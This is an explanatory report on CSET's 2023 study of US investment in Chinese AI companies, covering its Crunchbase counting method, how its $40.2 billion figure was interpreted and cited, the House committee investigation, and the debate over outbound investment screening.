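# CSET's study of US investment in Chinese AI companies, and the investment rules that followed

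## What the study set out to answer

In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, Weinstein and Luong (2023) tried to establish who in the United States was helping to fund China's artificial intelligence industry. Outbound investment is investment by US persons or firms in companies abroad, and most of the US policy debate about it concerns China. In February 2023, the United States had no general outbound investment screening, meaning government rules that require investors to report such investments or that forbid them.

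Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that provides policymakers with what it calls nonpartisan analysis. CSET had planned to focus on AI and advanced computing for its first two years, according to a note in an early CSET report, Hannas and Chang's *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019). Weinstein, a research fellow, had studied China's research system and technology transfer to China. Luong, a research analyst, followed AI investment and had written about Chinese industrial policy. CSET released their study on February 1, while the Biden administration was preparing to restrict US funding of Chinese technology companies, according to Alper's Reuters article, *US investors have plowed billions into China's AI sector, report shows* (2023). Weinstein and Luong revised the study on February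 16 after Qualcomm, a chip designer they had named as an investor, gave them new information.

CSET wanted to identify the main US investors active in the Chinese AI market and the Chinese AI companies that had received US capital. It used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, and found 167 US investors taking part in 401 transactions from 2015 to 2021. In its notice of the launch event, CSET asked more broadly how much US capital supports China's ambitions in AI. That question is harder to answer, because a database can list the investors in a deal without recording how much each of them invested.

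### How venture capital reaches a company

Most of the deals Weinstein and Luong found were venture capital (VC) deals, in which investors buy stakes in young private companies. The money usually passes through a fund. Pension plans, university endowments, wealthy individuals, corporations and government investors supply the capital as limited partners. General partners manage the fund, choose the companies and often advise them. Both earn their return when one of the companies lists on a stock exchange or another firm buys it. Some institutions commit large sums to venture capital. Yale aimed to hold 23 percent of its $31 billion endowment in it, according to *The Weaponization of Capital* (2022), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank.

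Start-ups raise money in successive rounds. The earliest have names such as angel, pre-seed and seed. Later rounds are usually lettered (Series A, Series B and so on) and tend to be larger. Several investors, often from different countries, may join the same round, so a pension plan in one country can own a small part of a start-up in another without having chosen it or knowing much about it.

Outsiders learn about these deals mainly when the participants announce them. According to the FDD memo, no public reporting rule required venture firms to disclose their investments or name their limited partners. Many firms publicised deals because publicity is good for business, but they rarely gave the exact terms.

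### Screening in one direction

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), drawn from several government departments, reviews a small share of inbound foreign investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign investor control of a US business and raise security concerns. Congress widened the committee's powers in 2018 through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, largely because of Chinese investment in American technology.

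Early drafts of that act would have let CFIUS review some outbound investments, such as joint ventures that US companies set up in China. Congress weakened or removed those provisions, partly under pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Congress reformed export controls instead, on the reasoning that if the danger lay in technology leaving the country, the government should regulate the technology, not the investment.

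This fitted US policy since the Second World War, which had been to promote open investment and limit outgoing capital mainly through sanctions on particular countries, activities or organisations. *An Outbound Investment Screening Regime for the United States?* (Hanemann, Witzke and colleagues, 2022), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group and the National Committee on US-China Relations, compared the ten largest economies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. It found that only South Korea and Japan had formal outbound restrictions or review requirements beyond sanctions and export controls.

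### The debate before February 2023

Those who wanted outbound screening had different dangers in mind, and a rule designed for one would not necessarily help with another.

One worry among policymakers, according to Weinstein and Luong, was that US capital, including money from public employees' pension funds, was reaching companies that actively supported China's People's Liberation Army. China's policy of "civil-military fusion", which joins commercial and defence development, added to this worry. Hanemann and colleagues judged that this policy, together with the absence of the rule of law, made it virtually impossible for Chinese firms to keep their technology from the armed forces.

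Supply chains were a separate concern. The COVID-19 pandemic had exposed American dependence on China for protective equipment and other goods, and the leading bill in Congress, the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, was largely a response to that dependence. Senators Bob Casey, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced a version in May 2021. It would have required businesses to notify a new committee under the US Trade Representative before moving a "national critical capability" to a country of concern. The committee could then have recommended that the president block the move. The bill defined critical capabilities to include sixteen kinds of infrastructure, from agriculture to nuclear power. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with factories and production lines, and a seed investment in a Beijing software company was at most a marginal case.

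The fear closest to the CSET study was that American investors would provide know-how along with money. In July 2021 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the administration was looking at outbound investment that could "circumvent the spirit of export controls". *Controlling Investment*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quoted this remark in order to oppose the idea. Sarah Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease made the worry more precise in the Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon* (2022). They argued that export controls can stop a specific transfer of technology, but that a chip factory also needs experienced managers to make good chips in quantity, and an American investor may provide that experience without exporting any controlled item.

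The export controls soon became much stricter. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips with military uses (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) had called computing-related technologies, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and leadership in each a national security imperative. Weinstein and Luong saw the October controls as an attempt to lay the groundwork for later policies to slow China's progress in AI. The controls also made the remaining gap easier to see, because an American could be barred from selling a chip to a Chinese company and still be free to finance that company's effort to design its own.

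Congress had not closed the gap. The House put the Casey–Cornyn bill into a larger package on competition with China, the Senate left it out of its own, and the sponsors narrowed it in June 2022, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *Despite Setbacks, Strong Support Remains for Outbound CFIUS Legislation*. The US Chamber of Commerce criticized even the narrower text, warning of "unworkable compliance concerns" and saying it touched nearly every sector of manufacturing and agriculture, according to Clifford Chance's *US Lawmakers Seek to Establish Outbound Investment Review Regime* (2022). Legislators dropped the bill from the CHIPS and Science Act that summer. On September 27, eight of its supporters, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, wrote to Biden asking him to act by executive order while Congress deliberated (Office of Senator Bob Casey,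 2022).

Patrick McHenry, the senior Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, replied within a week in a letter to Sullivan. McHenry (2022) pointed out that inbound screening is based on the premise that an investor's home government may endanger the country receiving the money. Supporters of outbound screening held that the receiving country could endanger the investor's, and he wanted a theory of risk that covered both cases. He doubted that withholding equity would hurt China, which had $3 trillion in reserves, and asked why it could not simply buy whatever advice American investors gave. He also objected that the administration seemed ready to regulate flows it had not yet measured, and wrote that the government should map the problem before designing solutions.

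### What was known about the money

The figures in circulation show that McHenry had a strong case on that last point. In *Testimony of Senator Robert P. Casey, Jr. of Pennsylvania*, Casey (2022) told the Senate Banking Committee that US firms had invested over $200 billion in Chinese artificial intelligence companies in 2020. He took the number from earlier testimony by Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, who had attributed it to Securities and Exchange Commission data.

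The best independent figures make that number very hard to accept as new money for AI companies. Hanemann and colleagues estimated that US investors put nearly $150 billion of direct investment into China from 2010 to 2020 across all industries, including Tesla's Shanghai factory and the Disney and Universal theme parks. They estimated US venture capital in China since 2010 at nearly $60 billion, also across all industries. Casey's figure for AI in a single year roughly equals everything they counted over a decade. It probably reflects the value of shares that Americans held in large listed technology companies, rather than money given to start-ups.

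Their study also traced US venture investment in China over time, which climbed from 2014, reached $20 billion in 2018 and fell to $3 billion in 2020. These totals include only the estimated US share of each funding round. Rhodium later gave a lower peak for 2018, $14.4 billion, which it labelled technology financing, and reported that US venture capital in China had dropped to $1.3 billion in 2022, the lowest in ten years (Goujon, Vest and Hanemann (2023), in *Big Strides in a Small Yard*). Most of the investment had therefore already stopped by the time Washington was close to restricting it.

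Hanemann and colleagues also estimated how much US investment the Casey–Cornyn bill might cover. They sorted 6,309 US direct investments in China between 2000 and 2019 by industry and found that 43 percent, worth about $110 billion, were in industries the bill treated as critical. Car parts, chemicals and industrial machinery had the most investments. Many of these investments probably posed no threat to American supply chains. They presented the result as a sign of how loosely the bill defined its terms, and did not claim that a committee would have blocked, or even reviewed, that many deals.

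Policymakers could learn little about AI from any of this. The Rhodium data grouped companies under broad headings such as health, financial services, or information and communications technology, and a firm that builds facial recognition or self-driving software could fall under several of them. The totals also didn't show which American investors were involved, a question Weinstein and Luong took up.

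### The four recommendations

Weinstein and Luong concluded that US investment in Chinese AI companies appeared limited but was still enough to justify a closer look. They also thought the US government could not monitor, measure or regulate it effectively. They advised policymakers to fully understand American financial and technological support for these companies before acting on any concerns, and then to proceed cautiously. CSET's published summary gives four recommendations.

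The government should begin by identifying clear policy objectives for any outbound screening, because the 2022 debate shows that screening suits some objectives better than others. Danzman and Kilcrease had already argued that screening was a poor remedy for fragile supply chains, since blocking an investment abroad does not make a factory in the United States profitable, but that it could plausibly slow the development of Chinese technology.

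Weinstein and Luong next proposed a pilot programme to collect data on US investment in China. They also wanted revised disclosure requirements for US-based funds and for US firms that invest in Chinese companies, particularly in sectors critical to national security.

Their other two proposals would adapt lists that the government already kept. The Treasury's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List names companies in China's defence and surveillance technology sectors, along with firms that own them or that they own. ("Non-SDN" separates it from the Treasury's much harsher list of Specially Designated Nationals, whose assets Americans must freeze.) Americans may not buy the publicly traded securities of a listed company, even through an index fund. They may keep shares they already own and go on trading goods and services with the company, as the Treasury's sanctions office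 (OFAC) explains in *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*. The ban does not affect people who fund start-ups, because start-ups have no publicly traded shares. Weinstein and Luong recommended that the Treasury work with other agencies to expand and revise the list's scope, possibly to include privately held companies that can attract venture capital, as well as critical sectors beyond defence and surveillance. For this to affect venture investors, the Treasury would also have to extend the ban beyond publicly traded securities, a change that Danzman and Kilcrease had proposed five months earlier.

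The Commerce Department first published its Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons programmes. It has since added organisations for other activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. Anyone sending specified American goods, software or technology to a listed organisation needs a licence, which officials often refuse. Other dealings remain legal, though the department urges caution, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). Danzman and Kilcrease noted that, as a result, no law stopped Americans from investing in Huawei, the telecommunications company that Washington had spent years trying to cut off from US technology. Weinstein and Luong recommended a mechanism to prevent US investment in companies on the Entity List. It could restrict future investment and require investors to give up existing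 stakes.

Under Weinstein and Luong's recommendations, a Chinese AI company on neither list could still raise money from Americans, who would have to disclose more about those investments. Danzman and Kilcrease had gone further, proposing an outright ban on investing in Chinese makers of arms-embargoed technology and, in a later phase, mandatory screening of semiconductor investments. But Weinstein and Luong went further on forced sales, an idea that fits a little awkwardly with their advice to understand the investment flows first. The Atlantic Council paper had warned that making Americans sell early-stage holdings would probably cause them heavy losses.

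## How the study counted, and what its figures mean

To identify American investors in Chinese AI companies, Weinstein and Luong needed a list of those companies, a record of the funding they had raised, and a rule for deciding which investors were American. They took their data from Crunchbase. CSET explains how it usually works with that database in the methodology for its *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, an online tool that compares countries' AI research, patents and investment. The study's rules may have differed in detail, but the tracker's methodology shows the choices that any such count involves.

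### From company records to a count

There is no single objective definition of an AI company. Crunchbase attaches an "artificial intelligence" tag to some companies, based on what its registered users submit. For the tracker, CSET counts a company as an AI company if it has the Crunchbase tag, if its business description contains certain AI-related keywords, or if another CSET database credits it with at least one AI publication or patent. The resulting list is broad. It counts an established manufacturer that uses AI in its products in the same way as a start-up that works only on AI.

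Different tests for what counts as an AI company can produce very different lists. In CSET's *Identifying AI-Related Companies*, IBM ranked first in the world by AI patents since 2010 but missed the top ten on two of the three other measures.

The tracker assigns a corporation that invests its own money to the country where it has its head office, and a fund to the country where the firm that manages it has its head office. In CSET's example, a San Francisco investment firm counts as American even if most of the people who supplied its capital are Chinese. Osawa reports in *Sequoia and Other U.S.-Backed VCs Are Funding China’s Answer to OpenAI* that American institutions, including university endowments, backed Chinese venture firms such as Sequoia Capital China and Hillhouse Capital Management, which then funded Chinese AI start-ups. A count by headquarters treats that money as Chinese,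 so it misses some of the pension and endowment capital that had worried policymakers.

A funding round counts as one transaction, however many investors join it. The tracker includes venture capital rounds, private equity deals, and mergers and acquisitions, but not loans, grants or crowdfunding. It covers only companies not listed on a stock exchange, so it excludes American holdings in China's big listed technology companies, which probably account for Senator Casey's $200 billion.

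When the size of a deal is confidential, CSET's tracker can estimate it as the median size of rounds at a similar stage in the same country and year. CSET warns that it has little insight into how Crunchbase collects and classifies its data. It expects gaps but considers the database relatively comprehensive.

### The results

The 167 US investors took part in 401, or 17 percent, of the 2,299 transactions that Weinstein and Luong found. Those 401 transactions raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. About 365 of the 401 transactions, or 91 percent, were at venture capital stages.

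CSET also reported that Chinese investors alone accounted for 92 percent of transactions and at least 71 percent of their value. These are shares of the transactions with no US participation, not of all transactions. Americans took part in 17 percent of all transactions, representing 37 percent of the total value, so Chinese investors alone could have accounted for at most 83 percent of all transactions and 63 percent of their value.

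Without the American-linked deals, 1,898 transactions worth $69.8 billion remain. Applying CSET's percentages to those totals gives this approximate division of the market:

| Investors in the transaction | Transactions | Share of all transactions | Value | Share of all value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one US investor | 401 | 17% | $40.2 billion | 37% |
| Chinese investors only | about 1,746 | 76% | at least $49.6 billion | at least 45% |
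| Other combinations without a US investor | about 152 | 7% | at most $20.2 billion | at most 18% |

CSET concluded that Chinese investors remained dominant. The deal count clearly supports this, since Chinese investors made about three quarters of the deals without any foreign partner. The evidence on money is less direct. Rounds with only Chinese investors may have supplied less than half of the total, although Chinese investors probably provided much of the money in the rounds they shared with Americans and others.

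### The most active investors

The law firm Winston & Strawn reproduced the study's list of leading US investors in Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of U.S. Venture Capital Firms* (2023):

| Investor | AI transactions in China | AI transactions elsewhere | Chinese share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGV Capital | 43 | 69 | 38% |
| SOSV | 38 | 246 | 13% |
| GSR Ventures | 33 | 29 | 53% |
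| BlueRun Ventures | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| DCM Ventures | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| Qualcomm Ventures | 13 | 48 | 21% |
| Walden International | 12 | 19 | 39% |
| Intel Capital | 11 | 133 | 8% |
| HAX | 11 | 73 | 13% |
| GL Ventures | 11 | 1 | 92% |

These firms had very different ties to China. Intel's investment arm made 11 Chinese AI investments, a small part of its worldwide business. GL Ventures also made 11, but only one AI investment anywhere else. GL Ventures is also hard to classify under the nationality rule, because it is the early-stage arm of Hillhouse, which Osawa describes as a Chinese venture firm. The numbers in the table can't simply be added up, because two of the firms may have joined the same round.

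CSET revised the study on February 16 because of new information from Qualcomm, but the main results do not seem to have changed. On the day of publication, Alper had already reported for Reuters the 13 investments by Qualcomm Ventures, along with the 167 investors, 401 transactions and $40.2 billion. CSET's revised summary has the same totals, and a table Winston & Strawn published that July still lists 13 investments for Qualcomm. CSET mentioned the new information in its correction notice but did not describe it.

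Alper also picked out some of the largest deals. Goldman Sachs was the only investor in a round for 1KMXC, a robotics company, and three US venture firms invested in Geek+, which makes mobile warehouse robots. According to CSET, only one of the companies with US investors was developing AI for military or public safety uses. This offers limited reassurance to people worried about direct support for the Chinese armed forces, because CSET sorted companies by their primary application. A company that sold mainly to businesses and occasionally to the police would probably appear under another heading.

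Some of the American investors had invested alongside Chinese companies that Washington put on the Entity List. The Commerce Department listed the speech recognition company iFlytek and the facial recognition company SenseTime on October 7, 2019. They were among 28 Chinese companies and agencies that the department accused of taking part in a campaign against the Uighurs (Fortune, 2019). GSR Ventures invested alongside iFlytek in a Chinese AI company after the listing. Silicon Valley Bank and Wanxiang American Healthcare had invested alongside SenseTime in Chinese AI companies before SenseTime was listed.

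Only GSR chose to invest alongside a company that was already on the Entity List. That company was iFlytek, and both firms put money into a third company. The Entity List did not prohibit any of these deals. Weinstein and Luong's proposed ban on investing in listed companies would not have stopped GSR either, unless the third company was also listed.

### Why $40.2 billion is not American money

Suppose a Chinese start-up raises $100 million, with $10 million from a US fund and $90 million from Chinese investors. The study counts the full $100 million toward the value of transactions with US participation, and would do the same if the US fund had put in $1 million or $99 million. If a second start-up raises $100 million from Chinese investors alone, half of the $200 million total went to rounds with US participation, but the US fund supplied only 5 percent of that total.

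Weinstein and Luong counted this way because Crunchbase often does not show how much each investor paid, and they said they did not know how much of the $40.2 billion came from Americans. US investors cannot have supplied more than the full value of the rounds they joined, so their share of the money in the data was at most 37 percent. Goldman's solo investment shows that the share was above zero, but the study's data do not allow a more exact estimate.

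Other figures suggest that the American part was well below the $40.2 billion ceiling. If the whole sum were American, Chinese AI companies alone would have received, in seven years, an amount equal to two thirds of Rhodium Group's estimate of US venture capital in all Chinese industries since 2010. Rhodium's estimate counts only the American part of each round. That seems unlikely, even though the two totals cover different periods and kinds of deal.

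S&P Global (2024) found that Chinese companies of all kinds raised $8.26 billion in 2022 in rounds that US venture firms joined. Rhodium put US venture capital in China that year at $1.3 billion, about 16 percent of that amount. If the same share held for the deals in the CSET study, about $6 billion of the money would have been American. This is a very rough guess, because it mixes two data sources and assumes that earlier AI deals resembled Chinese venture deals in general in 2022. Investors' own records would be a better guide, and a House committee later counted more than $1.9 billion that five US venture firms had invested in Chinese AI companies, according to the South China Morning Post.

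### Large averages and early rounds

Based on the study's totals, transactions with US participation averaged about $100 million ($40.2 billion across 401 transactions), and the rest averaged about $37 million ($69.8 billion across 1,898). Both averages are rough. If the totals leave out rounds of undisclosed size, the average for rounds of known size was higher, and if the totals include estimates for those rounds, the averages depend partly on the estimates.

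Even so, $100 million is hard to reconcile with CSET's emphasis on early investment. According to CSET's summary, 91 percent of the American-linked deals were at venture stages such as angel, pre-seed and seed. Rounds that early rarely come near $100 million.

A few very large deals could account for the difference. If the 365 or so venture-stage transactions had raised $20 million each, a lot for a young company, they would total $7.3 billion, and the other 36 transactions would have to average more than $900 million. But some of the large deals were probably venture rounds too, since the later lettered rounds can be huge. The Chinese computer vision companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu had raised more than $3 billion from private investors by the time the Commerce Department listed them in 2019, according to the trade publication AVCJ. Our World in Data, which publishes charts of CSET's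 investment data, warns that one-off events such as large acquisitions can distort a year's figures.

The 91 percent is therefore a share of the number of deals, not of the money invested, so it does not show that about $37 billion went to very young companies. PitchBook (2026), a rival data company, has found a similar pattern in Chinese AI more recently, with early-stage rounds making up the largest share of deals and later rounds becoming more prominent in value.

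The counting method probably also explains part of the gap between the two averages. Larger rounds tend to have more investors, so they are more likely to include at least one American. Suppose that every investor has a 10 percent chance of being American, whatever the size of the round, and that investors in a round pay equal amounts. A round with two investors then has a 19 percent chance of US participation (1 − 0.9²), and a round with eight has a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸). Americans would supply about a tenth of the money, but rounds with US participation would be larger than average and would account for much more than a tenth of the market's value. So the higher average does not show that Americans sought out bigger deals or made deals bigger.

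### "Funneled" and "funded"

Some reporters distinguished the total raised in a funding round from the American share. Alper said it was unclear how much of the funding came from US firms, and Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* attributed the $40.2 billion to the transactions as a whole. Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reported that American investors had "funneled" over $40 billion into 251 Chinese AI companies, treating the most they could have invested as the amount they did invest. The same article handled the harder figure correctly, applying the 92 percent only to transactions without American investors.

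A similar number appeared that July in a guest column by Tooba Awan for the news site Semafor. Awan worked at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private foundation concerned with American competitiveness, and supported restrictions on outbound investment. Awan (2023) wrote in *A call for overdue action to rein in outbound investment* that 243 US investors "funded" 474 Chinese AI companies with $40.29 billion through 760 deals from 2015 to 2023. The column does not name a database as the source of these figures.

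Awan's figures are hard to explain as an update of the CSET study, because they include 359 more deals and 223 more companies but only about $90 million more money. If the extra deals had all come after 2021, they would have averaged $250,000 each. There were probably too few deals in those years anyway. S&P Global counted 332 rounds with US venture investors across all industries, 216 in 2022 and 116 in 2023. Awan must have used a different database, a broader definition of AI, or a different way of totaling the money, and the near-identical totals may be a coincidence. The average deal in Awan's count is about $53 million, roughly half the CSET average.

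Researchers who start from the same database can get very different totals. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used data based on Crunchbase's AI category and reported 8,194 investments in 1,944 Chinese AI companies, with an estimated value of $85.7 billion. That is more than three times as many investments as Weinstein and Luong found, but about a fifth less money. The two counts may cover different periods or treat funding rounds with several investors differently, and ITIF cautions that reports define AI companies in different ways.

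PitchBook's figures for foreign investors are much lower than CSET's for Americans alone. Investors from outside China never supplied much more than 10 percent of the value of Chinese AI deals and took part in fewer than 3 percent of them, according to a summary in Crowdfund Insider's *China’s AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors*. CSET's figures for US participation were 37 percent of the value and 17 percent of the deals. PitchBook may count only the foreign part of each round, which would lower the share of value, and it may include many more small domestic deals, which would lower both shares. Percentages from the two sources cannot safely be compared.

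### The companies that databases miss

CSET had tested Crunchbase's coverage of China two years before the study. For *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021) worked with the software company Amplyfi to look for Chinese AI companies without relying on a business database. They collected 235,000 Chinese-language documents, nearly half of them from the technology news site 36Kr. One language model picked out organisations' names, and another looked for sentences that described an organisation as involved in AI. Chinese-speaking reviewers then checked 3,156 of the names and found 888 distinct companies among them.

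Crunchbase had records for 768 of the 888, or 86 percent, but it labelled or described only 134, or 15 percent, as having anything to do with AI. A Chinese database, PEData, did about as well, and the two together identified 184. The language models had made mistakes too, so Arnold and colleagues checked a random sample of 40 of the 704 companies that neither database connected with AI, and found that 28 had meaningful AI activity. If that proportion holds for the rest, the databases missed almost 500 AI companies in this group alone.

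Many of these were not the kind of company venture capitalists fund. They included an electric car maker and Sichuan Changhong, a television manufacturer whose sets have voice control. A researcher interested in specialised AI start-ups could reasonably leave them out. But the sample also included Yunmu AI, whose core business was using AI to analyse video for government and business customers. CSET's tracker would catch some of the overlooked companies through their patents and publications, but miss those that had neither.

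Because of these gaps, Weinstein and Luong probably undercounted both the total number of transactions (2,299) and the number with American investors (401). The effect on the percentages is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the missing companies had American investors as often as the others. They probably had them less often, since Crunchbase is an English-language database and a round that includes a well-known Silicon Valley firm is more likely to be reported in English than one between a provincial start-up and a local fund. If so, Americans took part in less than 17 percent of all investment transactions in Chinese AI companies.

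## Whether US investors bring more than money

The number of deals does not explain why American investment in Chinese AI companies should worry Washington. If Chinese investors could have funded the same rounds, the Americans who joined them made little difference. Weinstein largely accepted this, telling Nikkei Asia that Chinese AI companies would "find the money regardless", but thought a US investor mattered more because a company could then say "look, Intel backed me".

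Weinstein and Luong were concerned about intangible benefits, meaning what an investor brings besides money. An experienced venture firm can coach first-time founders and introduce them to useful people. Its reputation can also attract other investors, who find it hard to judge a start-up with no finished product and may take a famous firm's stake as a sign of quality. Their money then makes the company more attractive to the next group of investors. If this is right, a US firm that provides a tenth of the money in a funding round may have helped to bring in the rest.

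An investor's endorsement should help a company most when it is young, because a company about to list on a stock exchange already has products and customers. Weinstein and Luong therefore considered it important that most American-linked deals came at venture stages.

### What the study measured

Weinstein and Luong's deal counts showed that Chinese money was available and that Americans mostly invested early. They relied on examples for evidence that US investors also brought coaching, reputation and contacts. Their key findings include no comparison between companies with US investors and similar companies without them, and they said only that they were reflecting on the "potential effect" of the investments.

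One example is Eeasy Tech, which designs AI chips in the southern city of Zhuhai. According to Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Intel Capital's investment raised the company's profile and led a state-backed Zhuhai venture firm to invest too. The head of Intel Capital China was also to join the board, China Services Info reported in 2019. But according to the same report, Eeasy Tech was already on Zhuhai's official list of promising seed-stage companies, so a state-backed investor in the city could have found it without Intel's help.

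Good investors look for promising companies, and promising companies attract more money anyway. If a start-up raises more money after an American invests, that alone doesn't show that the investor helped. To isolate the investor's effect, researchers have to compare start-ups that received American investment with others that looked equally promising beforehand but didn't receive it.

The research on China is thin and mostly concerns foreign investors in general. Humphery-Jenner and Suchard (2013) found that foreign venture capitalists did not raise Chinese companies' overall chances of success, according to the survey *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021). Foreign investors also seemed to prefer selling their stakes rather than taking companies public, perhaps because they lacked the local knowledge and political connections that help with a listing. The survey also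 cites Guo and Jiang (2013), who found that Chinese companies with venture capital were more profitable and spent more on research than those without it. That comparison includes venture capital of every nationality, so it doesn't isolate the effect of American investors. Both papers predate the AI deals that CSET counted.

### How advocates used it

Dezenski (2024), of the FDD, cited the study in a January statement urging Congress to pass outbound investment legislation. Dezenski wrote that American companies had "invested billions" in Chinese AI. This is probably true, but the study does not establish it. Dezenski's footnote links to the passage where CSET says it does not know the American share.

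Dezenski's first proposal, much like CSET's, was for the government to collect basic information about the investments. Dezenski also wanted a screening system to rival CFIUS, which Weinstein and Luong had not recommended.

Others drew conclusions about the value of American investors. Fox News called the US investments "especially valuable" because 17 percent of the deals accounted for 37 percent of the funding, but that share reflects the size of the rounds, not the value of the Americans in them. A Semafor article argued that American investors' expertise and networks could help Chinese start-ups grow and undercut US competitors. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, posted an extract in July 2023 (CNAS, 2023). President Biden's executive order the following month also referred to "intangible benefits", as Ahmadi notes in *US Outbound Investment Screening Programme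 Targeting Investments in Chinese Tech Companies* (2023).

### The House investigation

In February 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *The CCP's Investors*, which gave much more detail on what US firms did for Chinese companies. The committee examined GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. The firms identified their Chinese AI and semiconductor investments and gave details on a selected group of them. The committee also read internal investment memos and interviewed senior executives at several firms.

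The committee concluded that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in companies that assisted human rights abuses, worked for the Chinese military or strengthened China's chip industry. This figure counts only the firms' own money, unlike CSET's $40.2 billion. About $1.9 billion went to AI companies, and $1.4 billion of that was Sequoia's investment in ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. The other $1 billion or more went to over 150 semiconductor companies, which the committee included because it thought any investment in Chinese chips helped China against the United States. The committee tied only about $180 million of the chip money to companies that supported the military.

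The committee also counted investments from the firms' yuan funds. Sequoia said its own yuan funds had no American limited partners, so some of the $3 billion was probably Chinese money. The committee included these funds because they often shared partners, contacts and a name with the dollar funds, so a start-up received the same expertise and goodwill from either. The total therefore depends partly on the idea that intangible benefits matter.

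The committee found many examples of those benefits. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, from 2001 to 2018. Tan also described advising the chip equipment maker AMEC on strategy and team building, finding it new shareholders and helping it develop customers. Walden told the committee that it often helped companies identify talent and meet other investors. GGV started a financial training programme with Tsinghua University, and GSR had a seat on the board of Moqi, an AI fingerprint-recognition company. When the US government investigated TikTok in 2020, the Sequoia partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed officials for a solution that would keep the app operating.

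These examples are good evidence that the firms supplied more than money, but weaker evidence that the help changed what the companies achieved. Some come from the firms' own publicity, and venture firms attract business by advertising how useful they are. The most detailed accounts are about chipmakers rather than AI developers. The committee also had no comparison group, though it quoted research that found companies with foreign venture investors were more likely to list abroad and to work with prestigious banks and law firms. Together with Humphery-Jenner and Suchard's result, this research suggests that foreign investors may help a Chinese company go abroad more than they help it succeed overall.

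The committee took its investment figures from the firms, so those figures are independent of CSET's Crunchbase data. For background, it did cite chapters that Weinstein and Luong had co-written for a 2022 book on Chinese AI.

### Objections to screening

Little published criticism addresses the study itself. Most critics object to outbound investment screening, and some cite CSET's figures in support. Ahmadi, a sanctions scholar at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, pointed out that 83 percent of the transactions and 63 percent of the money involved no US investor, and concluded that American involvement was "not crucial for China". But those shares describe the whole market, and US investors could still have mattered a great deal to some of the 251 companies whose rounds they joined, about a fifth of the 1,239 in the data. Ahmadi also accepted that Chinese funds lacked American funds'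 long experience in managing companies and scaling technology.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics raised a stronger objection to the argument when Schneider and Hauser interviewed him and Emily Benson of CSIS for *Outbound Investment Controls* (2023). He considered capital "pretty interchangeable" and had not seen a rigorous argument that American know-how and networks gave Chinese companies a huge boost. A Chinese investor who had trained at a US venture firm might be just as helpful. Schneider replied that the most sought-after Chinese companies kept letting Americans into their funding rounds, so they must have seen some advantage. His point is fair, but the advantage could have been better terms or an easier route to a US stock listing, and it does not show that the companies would have done worse without the Americans.

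Americans also earn returns from these investments when the companies succeed, and they may learn about Chinese technology. As Chorzempa described McHenry's position, the United States keeps Chinese investors off the boards of sensitive American companies because they might learn secrets, so Americans on Chinese boards should be able to learn some too. Benson warned that the US government would see less of China's progress as the two countries' technology sectors separated. An opinion piece in Time argued that American capital could buy influence over Chinese innovation and that restrictions would encourage China to rely on itself.

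The House committee's trouble getting information from investment firms suggests that the US government gets less of this knowledge than the argument implies. GSR cited Chinese data rules in declining to disclose exactly how much it had invested in several companies. Another firm said its staff in China were "scared to death" of providing even basic information about its funds. Investors may learn a good deal but be unable to pass it on. A reporting requirement could get some of this information without banning the investments, although Chinese pressure would make it harder to enforce.

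Chorzempa was also concerned that a badly drafted rule could obstruct US investment in allied countries' companies that happened to have a Chinese subsidiary, and could weaken the United States as a financial centre. Careful drafting is especially difficult for AI, which Luong compared to electricity when speaking to Nikkei Asia, because it runs through many industries and is not a sector of its own. Restrictions may also affect companies outside China. China Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, cited a report that HeyGen, an AI start-up that had moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, had asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to Americans. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington told the paper that US technology bans and screening of inbound and outbound investment had hugely influenced such developments.

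The House committee nevertheless wanted restrictions on whole sectors. It reasoned that a start-up may have no military or police customers when it first raises money but gain them as it grows. By the time its work is plainly objectionable, the American investor has already helped it. This is a strong argument for acting early, but sector-wide restrictions would also block investments in many companies that never work for the military or police.

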